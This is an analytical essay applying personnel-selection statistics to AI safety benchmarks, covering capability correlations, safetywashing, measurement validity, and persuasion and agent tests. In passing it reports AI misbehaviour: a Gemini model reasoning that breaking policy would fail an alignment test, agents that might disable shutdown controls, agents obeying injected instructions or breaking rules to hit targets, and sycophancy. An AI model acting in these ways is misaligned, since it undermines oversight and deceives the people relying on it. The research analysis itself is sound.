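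*The Relationships Between Traditional Selection Assessments and Workplace Performance Criteria Specificity* (Rojon, McDowall and Saunders, 2015) combined 67 studies with a total of 48,209 people. Ability and personality tests both predicted specific aspects of performance substantially better than overall performance. Because ability tests also predicted better, this alone doesn't show that personality tests add more to them when the outcome is specific. Personality tests add more when disposition predicts the specific outcome and ability doesn't.

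An overall rating can hide large differences in what ability and temperament predict. In an invented example with figures close to Project A's, ability correlates 0.63 with technical skill and 0.16 with discipline. A temperament score correlates 0.32 with discipline but is unrelated to both ability and technical skill. Technical skill and discipline correlate 0.10 with each other.

| Outcome | R, ability alone | R, ability and temperament | Gain |
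|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Overall rating, equal weights | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Overall rating, skill counts double | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.02 |

The temperament score predicts discipline equally well in every row. But to have an 80% chance of detecting its increment, a researcher would need about 70 people if the outcome is discipline and about 260 if it is the overall rating that counts skill double. With a typical sample of 40 to 70 employees and only an overall rating, the researcher would probably conclude that temperament adds nothing. An AI developer who records only how many tasks an agent completes could make the same mistake, because some outcomes depend on capability much more than others.

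The Army's priorities would have had this effect. About 700 officers and sergeants judged how much each of the five outcomes should count towards a soldier's overall performance in 20 jobs. They gave the most weight in 13 of the jobs to core technical proficiency, where temperament added nothing, and the least weight in all 20 to fitness and bearing, where it added most.

An overall rating is still the right outcome to predict for an employer who gives technical skill as much weight as the rating does, since predicting an unimportant outcome much better is of little use. Employers with a particular problem, such as theft, should measure it separately.

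## How AI safety benchmarks were found to track capability

Integrity and conscientiousness tests add predictive value to ability tests largely because they are almost unrelated to ability. Workplace researchers usually estimate the correlation at zero to 0.10. Many AI safety benchmarks correlate much more strongly with capability. In 2024, Ren and colleagues compared dozens of these benchmarks with a general capability score and found high correlations for around half, some above 0.80.

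### From benchmark results to a capability score

Ren and colleagues started with a table of results, with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks. The benchmarks included MMLU, two sets of mathematics problems, a medical exam and several tests of common sense. They analysed 26 chat models, which developers have trained to hold conversations and follow instructions, and separately analysed 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text.

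They standardised each column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no benchmark would count for more just because its scores were more spread out. Then they looked for the 12 weights that make the weighted sum of a model's results vary as much as possible from model to model (the squares of the weights have to add up to 1). Statisticians call this weighted sum the first principal component. If B is the standardised table and w is the column of weights, then:

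capability scores = B × w

This one number per model accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results and 78.3% in the base models'.

If the 12 weights were equal, each would be 1/√12, or about 0.29, and a model's capability score would be about 3.5 times its average standardised result. The highest-scoring chat model, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, scored 4.85, which would put it roughly 1.4 standard deviations above average on a typical benchmark. The lowest-scoring, Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat, scored −7.56, or about 2.2 standard deviations below average. The scores can only be used to compare models within the same panel.

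In the last step, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then correlated the two rankings. They call the result the capabilities correlation. They had already reversed the safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. For example, they used the share of attacks on a model that failed, not the share that succeeded. A positive correlation therefore means that more capable models tend to score as safer, and a negative one means that they tend to score as less safe.

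### Why one component dominates

The first component's 70.8% share of the variation follows almost directly from how strongly scores on the capability benchmarks correlate. If every pair of the 12 benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component would account for (1 + 11r) / 12 of the variation. Across the chat models, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.675, which gives 70%. This doesn't explain why models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others.

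Researchers have found the same pattern with other sets of tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) estimated that a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation across 12 tests. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), one component accounted for 75% of the variation across eight tests of Danish language and culture. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports the same percentage for 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks.

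Kearns attributes much of this to scale. Language models get smoothly and predictably better at predicting text as developers give them more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more text and more computation. Internet text contains arithmetic, arguments and historical facts, so a model that predicts it better tends to improve at many tasks at once. People have no equivalent of this scaling. The chat models in the 2024 panel ranged from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters, and such large differences in size are likely to produce a strong general component.

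Capability isn't completely uniform, though. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Three factors fitted best: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). The correlations between these factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, and all three factors rose with model size. But models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling. The sample was small and the three-factor model fitted rather poorly, so the exact number of factors is uncertain.

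Burnell and colleagues also noticed that two of the tasks most closely tied to the reasoning factor were BBQ, the social bias test, and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Developers often present both as safety tests. Their link to reasoning was a sign that they partly measured capability, a year before anyone checked safety benchmarks systematically.

### Training compute as a check

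A safety benchmark might correlate with the capability score only because both use, say, multiple-choice questions. Ren and colleagues therefore also correlated each safety benchmark with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model. Where nobody had published a figure, they estimated it as:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) would have taken about 8.4 × 10²² operations. Estimates like this were available for 21 of the 26 chat models.

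Compute and the capability score ranked base models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.965. This supports Kearns's explanation, but it also means that the compute results are not really independent confirmation. They do show that the overlap between safety benchmarks and capability isn't just a matter of test format.

### Which safety benchmarks overlap with capability

The table gives results for the chat models. Ren and colleagues report correlations as percentages, so their 82.2% for ETHICS is a correlation of 0.82.

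| Type | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 | 0.34 |
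| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| Resistance to misuse | Human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Moral tendencies | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Moral tendencies | Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP, biology | −0.88 | −0.91 |

ETHICS asks models to judge everyday moral situations. Its correlation with capability is almost the same as MMLU's (0.83), even though MMLU is one of the 12 tests that make up the capability score. TruthfulQA correlates with capability about as strongly as GSM8K (0.81), one of the two sets of mathematics problems, and much more strongly than MATH (0.62), the other set. A developer who ranked these models by ETHICS or TruthfulQA would have got about the same order as from a capability test.

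GPQA is an exam in biology, physics and chemistry. It counts as a safety benchmark here because its creators proposed it for research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor can't easily check. Wang and colleagues used the same exam as part of their measure of capability.

Ren and colleagues regard a correlation below 0.40 as low. The three bias tests meet that standard, but 26 models are too few to show reliably whether a correlation near 0.40 is above or below it. Even if the models were unrelated, a correlation of 0.33 would have a 95% interval of about −0.06 to 0.64. The models were related, since eight of them were different sizes of Qwen-1.5.

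Two versions of the same benchmark can also correlate very differently with capability. The correlation is −0.37 for BBQ's ambiguous questions, like the one about Maria and John, but 0.77 for its questions that contain the answer. For calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the result depended entirely on the scoring formula.

Negative correlations between safety scores and capability have to be interpreted differently from positive ones. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems, and a model's safety score goes up as it gets more answers wrong. More capable models know more, so they score as less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly points out that a safety test of harmful outputs may rate GPT-5 below GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design a weapon.

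Ren and colleagues correctly conclude that companies can't easily use WMDP for safetywashing, because making a model more capable lowers its score. But the sign of the correlation doesn't matter for incremental validity. A correlation of −0.88 means capability accounts for about 77% of the variation in the WMDP ranking, compared with 67% for ETHICS. Someone who already has capability results therefore learns even less about these models from WMDP than from ETHICS. WMDP is more useful for its main purpose, testing methods that remove hazardous knowledge from a model, because a model that had lost this knowledge but was otherwise just as capable would score better than its capability predicts.

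Ren and colleagues say their results generally don't change much with base models. This is true of most of the high correlations, such as GPQA's, which is 0.80 for base models and 0.78 for chat models, but much less true of the others. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, the correlation is 0.31 for base models and −0.37 for chat models, while for CrowS-Pairs it goes from −0.32 to 0.29. For human-written jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model into a harmful task, it is −0.79 for base models and −0.31 for chat models. A likely reason is that base models haven't learned to refuse, so weak ones fail to help mainly because they lack the ability. The low correlations therefore depend heavily on how developers trained the models and aren't fixed properties of the benchmarks.

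To be useful for safetywashing, a benchmark also has to show a noticeable gain when capability goes up. Ren and colleagues call this its slope, and note that MACHIAVELLI scores hardly differed between models. A reader of *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, their online summary of the paper, complained that they never define the term. If it means the slope of a regression line, then:

slope = correlation × (spread of safety scores / spread of capability scores)

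The spread of capability scores is the same for every benchmark on a given panel, so the slope adds only how much the safety scores vary to what the correlation already shows. The reader suggested reporting this variation directly, which is sensible because a company can't advertise a half-point gain on a safety benchmark, however well the benchmark tracks capability.

### Moral knowledge and moral tendencies

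Scores on ETHICS rise with capability (0.82), while good conduct on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test falls (−0.50 and −0.67). Ren and colleagues suggest that the results differ because ETHICS tests knowledge of what is right, while the other two test propensities. MACHIAVELLI puts models through text-based adventure games and counts how often they seek power or harm others. The sycophancy test checks whether a model repeats the opinion a user has just stated.

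This is the distinction between ability and disposition under other names. Ren and colleagues warn against using it to decide which benchmarks to trust, because a test of propensities may still measure capability. They say researchers have to check each benchmark's correlation with capability, and that without such tests, intuitive distinctions of this kind "should never be relied upon or taken seriously".

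Their data justify the warning. TruthfulQA tests a model's tendency to repeat false beliefs, which sounds like a propensity, yet its correlation with capability is 0.81. The deontology part of ETHICS, which covers duties and obligations, tests moral knowledge, but its correlation is only 0.39. Sycophancy is a propensity, yet its correlation with capability is slightly stronger than Chatbot Arena's, with the opposite sign. At most, the distinction helped to predict the direction of the relationship for three benchmarks, but it didn't predict which scores would be independent of capability.

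### How well the results hold for newer models

The panel consists of models from 2023 and 2024 that anyone can download. Ren and colleagues mostly left out closed models because they couldn't get the data that some of the tests require. When they included GPT-4o in a shortened version of the capability score, it scored clearly higher than every model in the panel. Models have improved enormously since then, so the figures come from models that developers have mostly replaced.

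In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, Ren and colleagues say that TruthfulQA seemed less closely related to scale when models were weaker, and they predict a similar change for sycophancy. If they are right, its correlation with capability will rise from −0.67, pass zero and become positive as developers learn to train sycophancy out of their best models.

Newer studies have used different models and benchmarks, so none is an exact replication. In the most similar one, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) collected the results of 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 evaluations of behaviors such as deception, factual accuracy, sycophancy and cheating on programming tasks. The average correlation between two evaluations was 0.107, far below the 0.675 for capability benchmarks in 2024. The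 first component accounted for 28.2% of the variation. That is less impressive than it sounds, because with so few models some pattern always turns up by chance. When the team shuffled the scores at random, the first component usually accounted for between 15% and 21%.

They then averaged each model's results on GPQA, a mathematics competition and a programming benchmark into a capability score, and removed from the evaluation results whatever that score could predict. The average correlation between evaluations fell to 0.063, so capability explained about two fifths of the already weak agreement. But the first component still accounted for 28.8% of the variance. Something other than capability, as measured by those three tests, seems to make some of these models do better on many of the evaluations.

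This result is more encouraging for safety benchmarks than the 2024 results, but it comes from only 13 models, all made by one company. If these models differ less in capability than the earlier panel did, that alone would weaken the correlations between their scores and capability, as range restriction does among employees. The analysis also concerns what the 33 evaluations share, so it doesn't show how many of them would individually have a high capabilities correlation.

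Results for agents are mixed. Wang and colleagues found that the official score on R-Judge, the test of recognising unsafe behaviour, correlated 0.76 with MMLU. Specificity, another R-Judge score, correlated 0.85 with MMLU across their first nine models but was almost unrelated to capability across 20 models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, notes early evidence from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own, so negative correlations between safety and capability may turn out to be common for agents.

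A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark a good one, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) later tested some of the benchmarks that they had found to have low correlations. The experiment trained 11 of the smaller chat models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for satisfying simulated users. Some of these users wanted approval for a bad decision, such as taking up smoking to lose weight, or wanted the model to share their politics. The researchers measured, in three settings, how much more harmfully each model came to treat these users than the rest.

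They compared this with the models' scores on seven safety benchmarks from the 2024 study, including MACHIAVELLI, the sycophancy test and the three bias tests. Only three of the 21 correlations were statistically significant. Two were for Discrim-Eval and had opposite signs. The third was large (−0.87) and came from the setting where users asked a general chatbot for advice. In that setting, models that had been less sycophantic on the benchmark did less harm after training.

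Capability may explain some of this apparent predictive power, because it correlated 0.90 with harm in the same setting, and more capable models tend to be more sycophantic. Eshuijs and colleagues give the simple correlations, so the increment has to be calculated using the partial correlation formula. If sycophancy scores and capability correlated −0.67 among these 11 models, as they did in the full panel, the partial correlation with harm would be −0.83, which is a large increment. If they correlated −0.90, it would be −0.32, and 11 models are far too few to distinguish that from zero.

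### Reporting the correlation

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new safety benchmark report its capabilities correlation. They also recommend that designers look for safety properties that don't rise with capability, and that companies not call a model safer unless its safety has improved more than expected from its capability. They add that researchers should recheck the correlations regularly, because new training methods can change them.

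The advice rests on the view that if a safety problem shrinks as models get more capable, ordinary progress will deal with it, so safety researchers should work on the problems that remain. This argument applies to hill-climbing benchmarks, which researchers try to get higher scores on, but not to diagnostic benchmarks, which check whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability.

Ren and colleagues also want training methods that tie safety to capability, so that every more capable model is automatically safer. This goal is in some tension with the first part of the advice. If all developers used such a method, the benchmark for that kind of safety would start to correlate highly with capability. It would then look like a bad benchmark, even though the correlation would be a result of the method's success.

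### Whether holding the model constant is enough

Researchers could instead keep the benchmarks and agree to test a safety method by comparing two versions of the same model, one with the method and one without. The two versions have much the same capability, so even a benchmark that tracks capability closely could reveal a real improvement. Ren and colleagues reject this as a general solution. They say such norms have historically been weak because people ignore them once a benchmark becomes popular.

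They give two examples. Early research on whether image classifiers can handle blurred or noisy pictures used scores adjusted for general accuracy, but later work moved away from them. BBQ includes questions that contain the answer only as a comparison for its ambiguous questions, yet Google reported results on the answerable ones as a safety measure for its Gemma models. Desai and colleagues' findings on more recent releases suggest that this practice has continued.

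But Ren and colleagues also note that researchers who study how well models detect unfamiliar inputs commonly follow this norm by keeping the model constant. In a more recent case, the OpenAI experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two versions of a model from the same starting point with the same amount of compute. For one version, they replaced 5% of the usual training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. This version did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that were not part of its training, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. General scaling can't explain that difference, but the training could still have raised capability as a side effect, so it matters that researchers report capability results for both versions. The paper reports no losses on tests of intelligence, which doesn't rule out a gain that would have inflated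 the safety scores.

The same paper also compares models without this control. It reports that scores for the beneficial traits rose steadily from o3 to GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and suggests that OpenAI's training was already moving models towards the desired behaviour. Capability also rose over those generations, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the training.

The claim that norms are too weak seems about half right. Norms can work in experiments on training methods, where the researchers have to train a comparison model anyway, but they fail when companies announce new models. A new model usually differs from the last one in size, data and training, and the company has a reason to give safety the credit. A stronger norm also wouldn't help a developer who is choosing between models from different companies, because the developer can't hold the model constant and has to adjust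 for capability statistically.

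## What a correlation with capability does and does not show

A safety benchmark can rank models in much the same order as a capability test and still measure safety, because some kinds of safety are clearly related to capability. Ren and colleagues come close to saying that such a benchmark doesn't measure safety when they write that a high correlation means it "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes". That conclusion follows only if real safety is unrelated to capability.

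### When more capable models really are safer

Suppose a benchmark counts how often an agent that manages a company's files deletes the wrong one. More capable models misread fewer instructions, so they should make this mistake less often. Ren and colleagues themselves say that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. Even a perfect benchmark would therefore correlate with capability, and a lack of correlation would be a reason to doubt it. The benchmark would still measure safety, even if it added little to the capability results a developer already has.

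Safety and capability could also correlate without either affecting the other. A company with a large budget can afford more computing power and more safety training, so its models may do well on both kinds of test.

### What is left after capability

Suppose a safety benchmark correlates 0.80 with capability. Squaring this gives 0.64, so capability accounts for 64% of the variation in safety scores and leaves 36% unexplained. The benchmark's reliability determines how much of that 36% is random error. The table below assumes the capability score has no measurement error.

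| Reliability of safety benchmark | Capability | Random error | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 64% | 5% | 31% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 20% | 16% |
| 0.64 | 64% | 36% | 0% |

"Something else" could be disposition, but it could also be a narrow skill that the capability score misses, or practice with a particular question format. A developer who knows only the correlation can't tell whether 31% of the benchmark's variance is left over or none.

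A correlation near zero is just as ambiguous, because a benchmark that scored models at random would have one too. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, show how to check for random scores. They ran nine automated tests of persuasion on 15 models. In one test, MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist who tries to talk another model into donating money. The amount raised correlated −0.04 with capability, but the test's reliability was 0.97, so random error can't explain the low correlation.

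The MakeMePay score combines skill at persuasion with willingness to run a con, because the researchers counted a refusal as zero dollars. Two of the models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, refused nearly every time. If more capable models are more persuasive but refuse more often, the two effects could cancel out, so a lack of correlation with capability wouldn't show that the score measures a single trait unrelated to capability.

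### Comparing models and changing one model

A benchmark can track capability closely across models and still reveal a real improvement in one of them. Ren and colleagues' example is the Brier score, one of the two formulas they used to score calibration. In its simplest form, it is the average squared gap between the model's confidence in its answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. For a model that is equally confident about every answer:

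Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The first term measures calibration, and the second depends only on accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time but always claims certainty scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A model that is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, which is much worse. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between Brier scores and accuracy, so they call it highly misleading to compare different models by Brier score.

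If a developer trains the overconfident model to claim 90% confidence instead of certainty, its score improves from 0.10 to 0.09. Its accuracy hasn't changed, so the whole improvement comes from better calibration, which can't be seen in the correlation across models.

### The multitrait-multimethod approach

A correlation with capability also doesn't show whether a safety benchmark agrees with other tests of the same kind of safety. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to study both whether tests of the same trait agree and whether tests of different traits are distinct. Researchers measure several traits, using the same set of methods for each, and put all the correlations in one table, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

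For example, an employer might measure honesty and diligence, each by questionnaire and by supervisors' ratings. The two honesty scores should correlate strongly, and more strongly than the two questionnaires do. If the two questionnaires correlate 0.70 and the two honesty scores only 0.20, the questionnaires may mostly reflect how people answer questionnaires rather than how honest or diligent they are.

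AI benchmarks don't fit neatly into such a table because nobody designed them to measure every concept by every method, and a new benchmark has no trusted standard to be compared with. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found recurring problems with what they set out to measure, their tasks and their scoring. Desai and colleagues therefore compared whole groups of benchmarks. They sorted 17 capability benchmarks into four concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 safety benchmarks into seven, such as refusal, bias and ethics, and ran all 56 on 53 models.

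They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model scored barely higher than the median one, and four on which scores depended too much on the format of the answer. In bAbI, one of the second four, the instructions asked for a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two words, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

Among the 48 remaining benchmarks, those for the same capability concept correlated with each other much more strongly than those for the same safety concept, with a difference in average correlation of 0.29. Weak older models don't explain this difference, which was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones.

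Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts. This fits Ren and colleagues' findings, but the average absolute correlation was only 0.04 higher. Desai and colleagues also didn't remove general capability from the scores, so some of the agreement between safety benchmarks may be due to capability.

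They then tested whether particular benchmarks fit another label better than their own. For each benchmark, they took its average correlation with the other group and subtracted its average correlation with its own group, again ignoring signs. BBQ accuracy, a social bias score, fit reasoning better than its own label by 0.15, and the fairness test in DecodingTrust fit knowledge better by 0.14. OR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests, fit its own label better than any of three capability labels, by at least 0.52.

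A positive statistic doesn't prove that a benchmark has the wrong label. Bias benchmarks agree so poorly with one another that one could fit another category better than its own without fitting any category well. The DecodingTrust result might also reflect a real effect of capability on fairness. In that test, models use details that include race and gender to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and models whose predictions differ more between groups score worse. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model that knows more about real inequality may produce larger gaps. If so, the test correlates with knowledge because knowledge lowers models' scores on this measure of fairness.

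### Testing for one trait or two

Rankings use only a model's total score on each benchmark. Desai and colleagues also analysed individual answers, using 37 benchmarks where each answer was simply right or wrong (or safe or unsafe). They used a method from educational testing called item response theory, which gives each model a trait level θ and each question a difficulty b:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

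A model whose trait level equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its level is one unit higher, the chance is 73%.

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted two versions of this formula to 80% of the answers and used each to predict the other 20%. One version gave each model a single trait level for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate level for each. If an ethics benchmark measured only capability, giving each model a separate ethics level should hardly improve the predictions. The table shows how much separate levels raised the AUROC, a measure of how well the predictions distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

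| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUROC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Ethics and any capability concept | 0.012 |
| Unsafe behaviour and any capability concept | 0.016 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

By this test, an ethics benchmark is no more distinct from a capability benchmark than two capability benchmarks are from each other. This result is stronger evidence of overlap than the 0.04 difference in the rankings.

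The large gain for refusal and over-refusal is harder to interpret. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so they score well on refusal and badly on over-refusal. The single-trait version can't represent a trait that raises one score and lowers the other. Desai and colleagues avoided this problem for privacy and unsafe behaviour by reversing the scores, but they don't mention doing so for over-refusal. Some of the 0.062 gain could therefore come from a single trait, general caution.

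The formula also assumes that each benchmark measures only one trait and that all questions separate strong from weak models equally well. When these assumptions fail, the two analyses can disagree. The bias benchmark CALM correlated 0.57 with a reasoning benchmark, which suggests overlap, yet modeling separate traits raised the AUROC by 0.063.

### How scoring affects agreement

Many safety benchmarks use a language model as a judge to decide whether an answer is harmful or counts as a refusal. Desai and colleagues tested whether the scoring method matters more than the concept being measured. For the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, they predicted the correlation between each pair from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring method (a judge or something else). In this prediction, sharing a scoring method had a weight of 0.526 and sharing a concept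 had a weight of −0.058.

But this comparison can't separate the two influences very well, because judges scored none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks and all but one of the refusal benchmarks. The exception, a multiple-choice test, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests, but it is only one benchmark.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) avoided this problem in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They took five benchmarks made up of requests for harmful help and scored the answers to each set of prompts with all five scoring systems. Across 13 models, changing the scoring system typically moved the share of unsafe answers more than changing the prompts did, with median standard deviations of 0.155 and 0.099. This was true of only eight of the models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive because their sample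 is small. One benchmark's scoring system labelled 97% of the answers to its own prompts unsafe, while the strictest of the others labelled about 12% of the same answers that way.

The choice mattered less for models at the extremes. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, while a model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 places.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also made a multitrait-multimethod comparison, with kinds of harm as traits and benchmarks as methods. Different benchmarks' scores for the same harm agreed more closely than one benchmark's scores for different harms in only four of ten harm categories. Benchmarks ranked models similarly for concrete harms such as fraud, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate. The high agreement within a benchmark could come from a shared scoring method or from a general tendency to refuse, since a model that won't help with fraud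 may also be less likely to write hate speech.

### Disagreement between tests of agents

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports an experiment with 12 models and four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and ODCV-Bench tests whether they break rules to meet performance targets. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email.

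Kendall's W, which measures agreement between several rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.10. Four unrelated rankings would average about 0.25, so the rankings showed no sign of agreement. But the test was weak. InjecAgent barely ranked the models, because ten of the 12 scored zero. On AgentHarm, eight of the 11 models that completed it carried out between 4% and 12% of the harmful tasks. Each model had 50 tasks, so chance could easily reorder those eight.

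Other differences are too large to be due to chance. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Wang and colleagues point out that tests of different behaviours can disagree and all be valid.

That defence doesn't work for the two prompt injection benchmarks. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the attackers' instructions in almost every AgentDojo test and in none of InjecAgent's. AgentDojo's results were consistent across four of its simulated workplaces, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.92. So AgentDojo seems to measure something reliably, but a developer can't assume that its results apply to other injection attacks.

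### Persuasion and manipulation

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested whether models have a stable tendency to manipulate. They gave six models tasks such as bargaining, debating and selling, and compared the models' rankings on five of the tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.055, and four of the ten pairs of tasks correlated negatively. They conclude that models have no such tendency.

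The conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. With only six models, correlations between unrelated rankings have a standard deviation of about 0.45, so the correlation between any single pair of tasks is weak evidence. The tasks also measure different things. The sales score is the share of a seller's answers that are misleading or false, while the debate score is how far the model shifts the jurors' beliefs towards a false claim. A model could be willing to mislead people but bad at convincing them, so a low correlation between these scores doesn't rule out a stable willingness to mislead.

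Dementaviciute and colleagues tested more models and checked the reliability of their tests. Eight of the nine tests were reliable enough to compare, but the average correlation between them was only 0.25. Correcting for random error raised it to 0.29, so random error explains little of the difference in how the tests rank models.

Some of the disagreement comes from mixing ability with willingness. In a test called False Claim, models have to argue for something untrue. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but 64% of its answers corrected the claim instead of supporting it. More capable models refused or corrected the claim more often, and scores on the test correlated −0.57 with capability. When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the answers that supported the claim, the test's average correlation with the other tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

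Removing capability from the scores changed which tests correlated. In one test, models try to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat, and in another they argue for a debatable opinion. Scores on the two correlated at 0.56 before the adjustment and −0.01 after it, so capability could account for all of the original correlation. The correlation between the meat test and False Claim rose from −0.11 to 0.39. Those two tests are related to capability in opposite directions, which had hidden what they have in common.

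### Why prediction needs its own test

The meat and opinion tests show that two tests can agree without measuring anything beyond capability. MakeMePay is reliable and unrelated to capability, but it agrees poorly with most of the other persuasion tests. Researchers therefore have to check separately whether a test measures something distinct from capability and whether it agrees with other tests of the same trait. Neither check shows whether a score predicts what a model will do in use.

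A measure can be useful even if its parts don't correlate with one another. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health. A safety score could work the same way. Resistance to prompt injection and refusal to carry out harmful tasks might be unrelated across models, yet each might help predict how often an agent causes harm. To test this, researchers need a record of harm from outside the benchmarks.

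## How ability gets into a disposition score and how designers keep it out

To score well on a test of disposition, a person or an AI model usually has to understand the questions, know or guess which answers count as good, and sometimes carry out a plan. All of this takes ability as well as the right disposition.

### Four routes

The simplest way ability gets into a disposition score is through understanding the items. Suppose an honesty questionnaire asks applicants whether they disagree that nobody should refuse to report a theft. An honest applicant who loses track of the negatives ticks the wrong box and looks dishonest. The AI benchmark BBQ has the same weakness, because a model that misreads one of its stories can look biased.

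Test takers can also score well by knowing the approved answer. A law student may know when a lawyer has to report a colleague and later fail to report one. The AI benchmark ETHICS mostly tests this kind of knowledge.

Someone who doesn't know the approved answer may still work out what the tester is looking for. Psychologists call this the ability to identify criteria, which means detecting what a selection procedure measures when that isn't obvious (Reznik, Krumm and colleagues, 2024, *Does understanding what a test measures make a difference?*). A candidate in a group exercise might guess that the assessors are counting how often each person invites others to speak. AI models make similar guesses. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) quotes a Gemini model that reasoned during a task, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test."

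Finally, some tests score actions that the test taker must be able to carry out. In a simulated shop, a kind candidate who can't work the till may get a low score for helpfulness. An AI agent that would disable a shutdown control but can't find the right file gets the same safety score as an agent that would never try.

Ability usually raises disposition scores because able test takers understand the questions, know the approved answers and can guess what the tester is looking for. The ability to carry out actions raises helpfulness scores but can lower safety scores, so a weak agent may look safer than it is.

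### What people should do and what they would do

Situational judgment tests let psychologists study how knowing the approved answer affects scores. A typical item might describe a nurse who notices that a senior doctor has prescribed the wrong dose, and list several responses. Designers can ask what the nurse should do, which tests knowledge, or what the candidate would do, which is meant to test a tendency.

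*The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity* (2009) reports an experiment with 2,184 candidates for medical college. All candidates received the same scenarios, with randomly assigned "should" or "would" instructions. The "should" scores correlated more strongly with cognitive ability, and because assignment was random, the wording probably caused the difference. Both versions predicted later performance about equally well.

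If two versions of a measure are equally valid, the one that correlates less with ability adds more to an ability test. Suppose ability has a validity of 0.31 and both versions have a validity of 0.25. If the "should" version correlates 0.35 with ability and the "would" version 0.20, the "should" version adds 0.03 to R and the "would" version adds 0.05.

But "would" instructions depend on candidates being candid. In earlier studies, where little was at stake, the wording affected average scores. Among the medical college candidates, it made no meaningful difference to average scores, probably because many people who wanted a place gave the best answer even when asked what they would do. They can't all have done so, because the two versions correlated differently with ability.

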